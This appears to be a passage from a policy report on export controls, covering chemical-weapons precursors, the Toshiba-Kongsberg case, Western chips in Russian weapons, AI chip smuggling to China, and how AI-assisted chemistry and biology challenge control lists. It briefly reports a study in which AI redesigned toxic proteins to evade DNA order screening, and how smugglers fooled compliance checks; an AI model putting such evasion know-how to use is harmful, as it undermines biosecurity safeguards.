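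The number of suspected programmes has fallen too. In the late 1980s the head of the CIA said that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons. In June 2026 the Australia Group named Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern for chemical and biological proliferation. The end of the Cold War, the treaty and the fall of several governments all contributed to the decline, and nobody can say how much licensing contributed.

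Libya offers some evidence that controls slow a programme down. It never declared a stockpile of nerve agents, and a second plant, at Tarhuna, never went into production. Suppliers had become far more careful after the Rabta scandal, though Libya was also under sanctions and close American surveillance.

In 2018, a UN panel of experts reported that governments had intercepted two consignments of acid-resistant tiles, suitable for lining a chemical plant, on their way from North Korea to Syria. The panel also listed about 40 earlier North Korean shipments to Syria that had got through. These figures don't show what share of chemical weapons supplies was stopped, because the total number of shipments is unknown and the 40 included many goods unrelated to chemical weapons.

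Nearly every attempt to measure deterrence has the same problem. A buyer who gives up leaves no record, and a refused buyer may have been honest. More seizures could mean better policing or more smuggling. A failed programme does not prove that controls worked either. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and free access to Japanese suppliers, but still could not get its plant to run properly. A state that fails to make nerve agents may likewise lack the skill.

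The best indirect evidence may be the weapons that Syria used. Flatoff gives an estimate of 1,400 deaths from the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, before Syria gave up its declared stockpile. Afterwards Assad's forces relied mainly on chlorine, and one of the deadliest chlorine attacks, on Douma, killed 43 people. They had clearly kept some sarin, because they used it at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. But they probably turned to chlorine, which is less deadly but available anywhere, because they had lost most of their nerve agent and had few places to buy the ingredients for more.

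## Where controls on electronics and machine tools have failed

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no inspectors and can't penalise anyone. Its members agree on what to control, then rely on their own licensing offices, customs services and courts to apply and enforce the controls. CSIS wrote in 2024 that fewer than 40 countries were willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 had poor oversight.

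CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor, also relied on its members to comply voluntarily. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that it had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no sanctions for members that ignored its embargoes. Each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the committee. In 1976 the United States asked CoCom to let an American firm sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, arguing that the Soviets could already get such presses from France. Investigators found that the French had exported them without asking CoCom. CoCom still turned the American firm down, because France never admitted to its own sales.

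### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Moscow had learned from the American spy John Walker how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided them. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

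CoCom banned the sale to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with more than two axes, or directions in which the machine can move independently, and these had nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to help an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian government that the computers were for that simpler machine. Wrubel notes that the model named on the Japanese application did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, yet no licensing officer questioned it, and nobody noticed that a different machine was shipped. Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check the goods, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to install them. A second contract followed in 1983 for four five-axis machines, which Toshiba Machine passed off as drilling equipment.

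Western intelligence agencies apparently knew nothing about this until 1985. Accounts differ on how they found out, but neither of the two versions credits a licensing officer or a customs inspector. In one, an employee of the small Japanese trading firm that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail his partners and wrote to CoCom when they didn't pay. In the other, Pentagon officials pieced it together from several clues, including that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

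Norwegian investigators came to suspect firms in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of similar sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that only West Germany's government had responded to Norway's requests for help.

The scandal led both governments to enforce the rules more strictly. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and planned to increase its licensing staff by about half. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a ban estimated to cost the firm more than $100 million, and planned to raise the number of its inspectors from 34 to 80. In 1988 a Japanese court convicted the company and two executives (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). Some members of Congress also wanted American sanctions on the firms. The White House objected that the real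 problem lay "in the shortcomings of national export control systems" (Reagan Library, 1987).

How much harm the machines did is still uncertain. King's College London cites estimates of the cost to the US Navy that range from $1 billion to $100 billion. A Pentagon official estimated that the machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development. But the Soviets had also made their own advances, and only two of the first four machines were in place by December 1983, so the propellers they cut can't explain any quieting of Soviet submarines before then.

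### What investigators found inside Russian weapons

The Toshiba machines were on CoCom's list, and the sellers had to lie to export them, but most of the foreign parts in Russian missiles and drones were never hard to buy. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian weapons and military systems that Ukrainian forces had recovered. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign component in them, most from American companies. At least 80 kinds were subject to American export controls. The rest, as many as 370 kinds, or about four in five, were ordinary commercial parts of the sort also used in cars, washing machines and telephones.

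In a January 2024 report, the Kyiv School of Economics and a working group on sanctions traced 95 per cent of about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons to companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions on Russia. Those companies may not have sold to Russia themselves. Manufacturers sell chips in bulk to distributors, who sell them to smaller dealers, and few manufacturers know where a given chip ends up.

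Russia must have built most of the weapons in RUSI's sample before the invasion, when many of their parts were legal to sell, so such counts don't measure how well the 2022 controls worked. Only components made after the controls took effect can show that parts got past them, and investigators have identified some by the date codes that manufacturers print on chips.

After 2022 the parts reached Russia mostly through resellers in countries that had not joined the sanctions, with paperwork that named a false end user or no verifiable one. China and Hong Kong became the main source. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also jumped after the invasion, especially in goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. The increase was far smaller than the direct trade it replaced.

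### The Common High Priority List

The American, European, British and Japanese authorities responded with a new kind of list, the Common High Priority List, which they first published in 2023. They looked at what Ukraine was finding in Russian weapons and listed the customs codes for such goods. By February 2024 the list had 50 codes in four tiers. The top tier has four codes, all for integrated circuits, and lower tiers include bearings, navigation equipment and machine tools.

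Unlike a Wassenaar entry, a customs code has no technical threshold, so the list covers cheap commercial chips that Wassenaar's drafters had good reason to leave uncontrolled. But a processor in a cruise missile has the same code as one in a toy, so the list can't work as a worldwide licensing requirement. Banks, shippers and exporters can instead use it to decide which orders from third countries to check more closely, and EU law requires exporters of these goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries.

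The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia imported $8.8 billion of these battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions. Imports of a wider group of components that the arms industry needs fell by 29 per cent, to about $22 billion.

The 10 per cent fall measures spending, and prices rose, so the controls may have cut quantities by more than that. In 2025 the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters had raised the price of export-controlled goods to Russia by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same kinds of goods sold to other countries. The two studies cover different periods and sellers, so their figures can't simply be combined. But if Russia was paying, say, 50 per cent more for its battlefield goods in 2023, spending 90 per cent of the old amount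 would have bought only 60 per cent of the old quantity.

An 87 per cent rise in chip prices matters little for a missile that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The same rise in the price of bearings and machine tools is a greater burden, because factories buy them in quantity.

### How many AI chips reached China

Advanced AI chips are new, expensive and made by very few companies. Wassenaar's members have not agreed on an entry for them, so individual countries and groups of countries set the controls. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

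*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the most thorough estimate of how much AI computing power smugglers have brought into China despite the controls. It measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

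Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. Its researchers made a supply-side estimate by adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, discounting for false or exaggerated claims, and scaling the total up for undetected smuggling. They made a demand-side estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The supply-side median was about 530,000, and the demand-side median was about 700,000.

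The supply-side figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI could only place between 10 and 80 per cent. It also depends on two cases that make up most of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. About 141,000 come from servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, and 111,000 from chips that appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers. But in December 2026, American prosecutors alleged that some of the Super Micro orders were for Megaspeed. If both counts include the same servers, the total is too high.

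Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

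The amount that investigators can document shipment by shipment is much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS considers these numbers almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that public records name explicitly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no evidence of any diversion, because the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Quartz reports that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him.

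### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have since brought several cases that would be hard to reconcile with Huang's view. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest, in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone. Non-working replicas allegedly replaced the missing servers when the manufacturer's compliance staff came to check. The accused include a co-founder of Super Micro.

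A new indictment in December 2026 added a Chinese executive, who allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radars.

| Announced | Case | Value | Outcome or stage when announced |
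|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence Design Systems: chip design technology sent to a Chinese university | | Plea agreement; $95 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, plus fines and forfeitures |
| November 2025 | A Florida property company allegedly used as a front for Nvidia chips | | Four arrests |
| December 2025 | "Operation Gatekeeper": Nvidia chips sent by a Houston firm | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas by the firm and its owner; two others charged |
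| February 2026 | Applied Materials: chipmaking equipment sent through a Korean subsidiary | $126 million | $252 million civil penalty |
| March 2026 | Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Three charged |
| March 2026 | 750 servers bought with allegedly false certificates | About $170 million | Three arrests |
| October 2026 | EarthMade Computer, of California: servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million | Owner charged and arrested |

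The Cadence and Applied Materials figures come from Fortune (2026). The Florida arrests come from Gerut (2025), *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, and the second March case comes from BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Kovar (2026) adds in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two shipping companies in Malaysia had paid EarthMade more than $176 million. Where the table records only charges or arrests, the allegations were unproven when prosecutors announced them.

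The Houston case shows how a domestic purchase can defeat an export control, as Aum Shinrikyo's purchases did in Japan. According to The Wire China, the firm's owner arranged to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo in what looked like an ordinary American sale. Lenovo says the buyer falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says over $50 million of the money came from China. According to Epoch AI's reading of the plea deal, about 1,800 of the chips are believed to have reached China.

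### The people who enforce the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency behind these controls, is small. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $191 million. Congress's auditors counted 218 licensing posts that year, which left fewer than 400 people for enforcement and everything else. One officer was responsible for checking on American exports across Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most of the servers in these cases allegedly passed. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about 13 times the Bureau's 2024 budget. But the FBI and customs investigators help the Bureau, and Congress raised its budget to $235 million for fiscal 2026.

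The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. The Bureau considers these five countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. An official will therefore review a buyer such as Megaspeed before the servers leave. But the rule also sends more applications to an office whose decisions had already become much slower, and a licensing officer is little better able to detect a false end-user statement than the Japanese officials who read Toshiba's.

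### Why electronics are harder to follow than chemicals

Electronics are harder to control than the precursors for chemical weapons. A military-scale chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of precursors, which relatively few firms make, and the isopropanol that Belgian companies shipped to Syria generated many customs entries. The electronics for a cruise missile would fit in a shoebox. A commercial chip is identical to millions of others, any of thousands of dealers may have a few hundred in stock, and the buyer can use a similar chip from another maker instead.

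Size and number can't fully explain these failures. Toshiba's machines were enormous and only a handful of firms could have built them, yet they still reached a Soviet naval shipyard. AI servers are heavy, carry serial numbers and contain chips from a company that knows its direct customers. In both cases the goods were easy to see, but the seller or buyer lied about them and nobody went to check for years. A government could control goods like these much better with more inspectors, though the same probably isn't true of two-dollar chips.

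### Did the controls fail?

Controls on electronics and machine tools failed repeatedly if their purpose was to keep listed goods away from a determined state. Russia kept building missiles, and China obtained hundreds of thousands of chips that American law forbade it to have.

Defenders of the controls judge them by a lower standard, counting a control as a success if it makes the buyer pay more and wait longer. The Toshiba case gives them some support. If the illegal machines saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years, as the Pentagon official believed, the embargo had been holding back Soviet propellers until Toshiba broke it. The high damage estimates therefore imply that CoCom's ban on these machines mattered a great deal, even though some people quote them as proof that CoCom was useless.

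The evidence on chips partly supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they had easy legal alternatives. Its median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is only about what xAI, one leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025. That is a serious leak, but Chinese companies would surely have bought far more without controls. High prices also reward smugglers and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to catch up, so controls that slow China at first may strengthen its chip industry later.

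On balance, there is good evidence that controls raised costs for both Russia and China, but not that they delayed either country by a useful amount, because hardly anyone has measured delay. For Russia, researchers could compare monthly missile and drone production with what the factories had planned, and use the date codes on recovered parts to see how long a new chip takes to reach a weapon. For AI chips, the test would be a physical count. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If inspectors made the same comparison at a random sample of large buyers, they would learn what share of chips goes missing, and could replace the guess of between 10 and 80 per cent for detection with a measurement.

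## Whether lists can keep up with AI-assisted chemistry and biology

AI could weaken control lists in three ways. Chemists could use it to design substances that no entry covers. They could also use it to find ways to make a listed substance from unlisted ingredients or with unlisted machines. And it could give people with little training some of the expertise that weapons programmes have had to recruit. Governments can add entries for new substances and machines, though slowly. Expertise is harder to control with a list, because lists mainly cover goods and documents, and beginners mostly lack advice and practice.

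### New substances

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that AI software for drug discovery could also propose highly toxic molecules. The most striking public results since then are in biology. In September 2025 a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. A month later a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxic proteins so that DNA companies' order-screening software often missed them. The team helped fix the software before publishing. The team made none of the toxins, so it could not say whether the redesigned versions would be harmful.

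The Microsoft result poses a difficulty for lists that identify toxins by name. A slightly altered protein can still be the listed toxin, but the name alone doesn't determine how much the protein can change before it no longer counts as that toxin.

No public evidence shows that anyone has made a chemical weapon designed by AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, reports that the model rarely produced new ideas in weapons-related tests and kept returning to the same design however the testers prompted it. That is one general-purpose model, and specialised design software may do better.

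### What happened with designer drugs

Drug laws have already faced a similar problem. Chemists make designer drugs by slightly changing a banned drug so that the law no longer covers it, and they have made most of them without AI. The EU's drugs agency recorded 101 new designer drugs in 2014, about two a week, and 98 in 2015. The number fell to 51 in 2017 and 26 in 2023, then rose to 47 in 2024, when the agency was monitoring more than 1,000.

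Governments at first banned the drugs one at a time. Mephedrone, a stimulant, was on sale in Europe by 2008. Britain banned it in April 2010, and in December of that year the EU told all its members to ban it. The United Nations didn't add it to its schedules until 2015. Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, members have six months to apply such a ban, down from twelve.

Several governments then banned whole classes of substances. In February 2018 the United States put all close chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl under its strictest controls. Congress's audit agency found that American police and customs encountered about 90 per cent fewer of these substances in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before. China, the main source, adopted a similar ban in May 2019, so the drop can't be credited to the American rule alone. Deaths from fentanyl itself, which was already controlled,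 kept rising until 2022. Dealers also began to sell nitazenes, a different family of opioids that the bans didn't cover.

Britain went further in 2016 and banned the supply of almost any mind-altering substance, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. A government review two years later found that shops had largely stopped selling designer drugs and that fewer adults used them. Street dealers had taken over much of the remaining trade.

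Broad class definitions have hindered research. Britain's 2016 definition for synthetic cannabinoids covered many compounds that drug companies were studying, and the government had to narrow it in 2019. American scientists complained that the fentanyl rule made it harder to study possible medicines, including compounds that might reverse an overdose.

Class-wide bans therefore worked better than single listings, but they led some sellers to switch to a neighbouring class and made some research subject to licensing. The Australia Group could follow the Convention's schedules and list whole families of precursors that have few civilian uses. Listing whole families of common industrial chemicals would subject a great deal of innocent trade to licensing.

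The comparison with designer drugs overstates the problem in one respect. A designer drug was legal to sell until somebody banned it, so every new molecule gave its maker a lawful market, but the general purpose criterion already covers new poisons. Drug makers could also test their products on paying customers. A weapons programme gains less from an unlisted molecule. It need not declare the substance, and suppliers may not need a licence to export the ingredients.

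### New machines and genetic material

In 2024 the Australia Group agreed to control automated peptide synthesisers, machines that join amino acids into chains. Drug companies use both short chains, called peptides, and long ones, called proteins. The machines had become faster and could make longer chains, and the Bureau of Industry and Security saw a growing risk that someone would use them to make toxins on the control list.

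The entry covers peptide synthesizers that are at least partly automated and can make 1 millimole (a chemist's unit of quantity) or more of peptide. If a machine makes several peptides side by side, officials add up the capacity of all its vessels. The drafters were able to control a new technology with an old method, a size threshold, because the machine's capacity can be calculated.

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government first asked for comments on controlling the machines. It proposed a control in April 2023, used the responses to inform the Group's discussions, and put the agreed text into force on 23 December 2024, 27 months after the first notice. The EU added the machines to its list in November 2025.

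Some companies objected that the control on automated peptide synthesizers would hurt American technological leadership and do little to stop biological weapons, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024). The first objection looks weak. The first notice drew five comments and the second none, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only 40 licence applications a year, about 16 of them from small firms. Some applications would come from universities and companies that wanted to share related know-how with foreign students or staff in the United States. The second objection is harder to answer, because nobody has published evidence that weapons programmes were trying to buy the machines.

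The same American rule dealt with a gap created by ordinary product development rather than AI. Centrifugal separators, which drug makers use to separate cells from liquid, were already on the list, but manufacturers had begun to sell a version with disposable parts that the old entry didn't properly describe. The Group's members judged the new version just as open to misuse and rewrote the entry.

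The Australia Group controls genetic material partly by what it does. Its pathogen lists cover genetic elements and modified organisms as well as the pathogens themselves, and part of the test is whether the material could make an organism more harmful. This test can cover a sequence nobody has seen before, but the exporter has to predict the sequence's effect. Members have had to revisit the text, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (January 2023) clarified these controls in American law.

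The Group also lists machines that make long stretches of DNA. The Federal Register's *Commerce Control List* (2021) extended the American controls to software for these machines. BlueDot's *Two case studies in using export controls to prevent bioterrorism* warns that benchtop machines let users make a pathogen's DNA "without any oversight". That is too strong for exports of the more capable machines, which need a licence, but fair for domestic purchases. Export controls also don't apply to domestic orders for finished DNA. DNA companies screen these orders, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

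In January 2025 the United States also imposed its own controls on some laboratory instruments through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025).

### Cloud laboratories

Requiring a licence to export a machine does little if customers can use it without owning it. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use over the internet. They write instructions in the provider's software, robots run the experiment, and the results appear online. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) examines each step of this process to see where export controls apply.

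Suppose a French university team hires a cloud laboratory in another country to test some compounds.

| Step | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| The team sends samples | Yes, if they are listed or a catch-all control applies |
| The team sends instructions | Probably not, unless they contain controlled know-how |
| The team uses the laboratory's software online | It depends on the country, because states disagree on whether online access to controlled software is an export |
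| Robots run the experiment | Unclear, because an automated service doesn't readily fit the definition of technical assistance |
| The laboratory sends back data | Possibly, but the exemption for basic research would often apply |
| The laboratory sends back a product | Yes, if it is listed or a catch-all control applies |

The Australia Group's lists work as usual at the first and last steps, where something physical crosses a border. But if the laboratory supplies the materials and returns only data, customs officers have nothing to inspect. Oddly, under the definition of assistance, a scientist at the laboratory who helps a foreign customer design an experiment might need a licence, while software that gives the same help might not.

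Catch-all controls could in principle cover what the lists miss, but they depend on someone knowing the customer's purpose. Brockmann and colleagues found that some providers screen the experiments customers request. Providers can check these requests for listed substances, but work on a new substance gives few warning signs, and a weapons researcher's order may look much like a drug company's. The Australia Group has published no guidance on company compliance programmes, although the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have.

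An automated laboratory records every instruction and result, so investigators should have evidence that might not survive in a conventional case. But in many countries, prosecutors must also prove that the exporter meant to break the law, which is difficult when a machine did the work.

The laboratories are also of limited use to a weapons maker. Brockmann and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone could produce military quantities in one without detection, so the risk is mostly in development and testing. In May 2025 customers still needed laboratory experience to set up an experiment well, and robots couldn't do every task. AI and robotics may already have eased both limits, but they have done less to help anyone produce military quantities or deliver a weapon.

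The first cloud laboratories opened in the United States and Britain, followed by China, Canada and Singapore. China and Singapore are outside the Australia Group, so even a perfect entry on the group's control list would miss some providers. *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* (Dress, 2025) reports that in June 2025 a biosecurity researcher urged an American advisory committee to put export controls on cloud laboratories and robotics, partly to keep the United States ahead in the field. Other governments would find a control harder to accept if it were also meant to protect an American lead. A rule that made every provider verify its customers would be more useful, since it would also cover customers at home.

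### What AI does for beginners

The best evidence on beginners comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a type used in gene therapy. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the ordinary internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' usual safety filters switched off. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

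Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

The trial had so few successes that it could detect only a very large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore leaves open whether AI helps beginners.

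Results on the smaller steps suggest that AI gave a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the stage. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values included no benefit.

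Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of its models fell over the weeks. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some work but often got details wrong in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences.

AI made a far bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill, and that many users got less from it than it could provide.

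### What developers found in stronger models

These results are already old. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, partly as a precaution, and judges that none has reached the higher one.

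Anthropic called the second judgment "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

To test Mythos 5.1, the company asked teams of biologists and AI specialists to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from those teams, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is good evidence that AI can help trained biologists work outside their own field.

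Experts who tested the same model on weapons scenarios disagreed about how much it helped. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The biologists' median rating was two out of four, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. The model also produced overconfident plans, invented figures and made errors of scale. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The models may therefore help experts more than beginners, which fits the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

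Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done in 16 hours, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No team scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these results in the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model was below the higher threshold but doubts that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

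Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, complains that Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold earlier in 2026 to count only the replacement of world-leading specialists, which made it harder to reach. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points to the heavy reliance on exercises with human experts. Anthropic is also judging its own product. These problems don't make Anthropic's conclusion wrong, but a government should want an independent test before basing policy on it. The obvious test is to repeat the 153-person trial with late-2026 models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

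According to Gounder, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that state-backed research groups were among the users. That headline goes further than Gounder's description, since research that could support a weapon may have another purpose. But many of these scientists presumably had laboratories, so they may be a more immediate concern than beginners.

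### How the speeds compare

Anthropic released at least five major models in the 165 days between 28 May and 9 November 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out five months later. The Australia Group held one plenary in those 165 days. The peptide control took 27 months, the Novichok amendment took 600 days, and a new Wassenaar entry can take about four years to reach national law.

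A new AI model matters to control lists only if it changes what somebody can make or obtain, so governments do not have to write an entry for every model, which they could not do fast enough. People using AI still have to acquire materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, test the result, produce enough of it and deliver it. Suppose a chemical weapons programme needs one year for research and planning and three for everything else. If AI cut the first year to a month, the programme would still take more than three years, about as long as governments need to agree on and adopt an entry. Planning a purchase with AI also does not make it easier to get a reactor or a drum of precursor through customs.

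Aum Shinrikyo's failure to get its sarin plant running shows how much production depends on skill. Better advice might have solved some of the sect's problems, so the failure doesn't rule out that AI could supply that skill.

The lists are likely to fall behind sooner in biology than in chemistry. Pathogens multiply, so a biological weapon needs far less starting material than a chemical one, and a programme makes fewer large purchases that a licensing officer could notice. Lack of skill is therefore a larger part of the obstacle to making one, and this is where AI may help most. Automated laboratories could also shorten the experimental work.

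Governments could narrow the gap without changing any treaty by adopting agreed entries as quickly as the United States did with the Australia Group's new precursors in 2020. They could also focus on controlling materials and machines that many production routes need, because those controls would stay relevant when AI suggests a new route.

### Using AI to maintain the lists

Officials can use AI too. The growth of biotechnology has increased the number of transfers they need to check, especially of software and know-how. SIPRI (2026) reports that states are increasingly discussing using AI to strengthen their export controls.

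Licensing authorities have so far mostly discussed using AI. Brockmann and Héau (2025) found in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* that few had announced any use of it. Their most concrete example is South Korea's nuclear export control agency, which uses an AI system to make a first classification of the many items that go into a power plant or research reactor. Customs services have moved faster, using AI to assign tariff codes and choose shipments to inspect.

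One proposal is to train a language model on a licensing authority's past cases. The model could check whether an exporter had classified an item correctly, flag documents that resemble earlier forgeries, and identify cases where a firm could use a general licence instead of applying for a separate one. An official would still make the decision. This could save considerable time, since British officials spend much of theirs on applications for goods that need no licence.

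AI could also help with drafting, although people have less experience using it for that. In 2023 the Australia Group found that its members were applying the entry on toxic gas monitors differently, because the text was unclear about how to measure a detector's limit. Software that compared a draft entry with thousands of real products might catch such an ambiguity before the text became law. For a family of chemicals, it could show which commercial compounds the wording would cover, which might have prevented Britain's problem with synthetic cannabinoids.

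Licence applications contain commercial secrets, so the law might bar an authority from training a model on them, and different agencies' computer systems often can't exchange data. Exporters are also buying AI tools, and a dishonest exporter could use one to describe a controlled item so that an official's software would pass it. Brockmann and Héau doubt that AI tools will ever replace adequate staffing and a final human assessment. Faster classification also doesn't speed up the slowest part of the process, which is getting some forty governments to agree.

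### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW first looked at how AI could help its own work. In April 2024 it held an expert meeting with IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and academic institutions, according to AiXist (2025), a consortium of non-governmental groups. That October it and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, where participants discussed the risks and ways to give developing countries access to the benefits (OPCW, 2025). It also set up an AI Research Challenge to fund projects.

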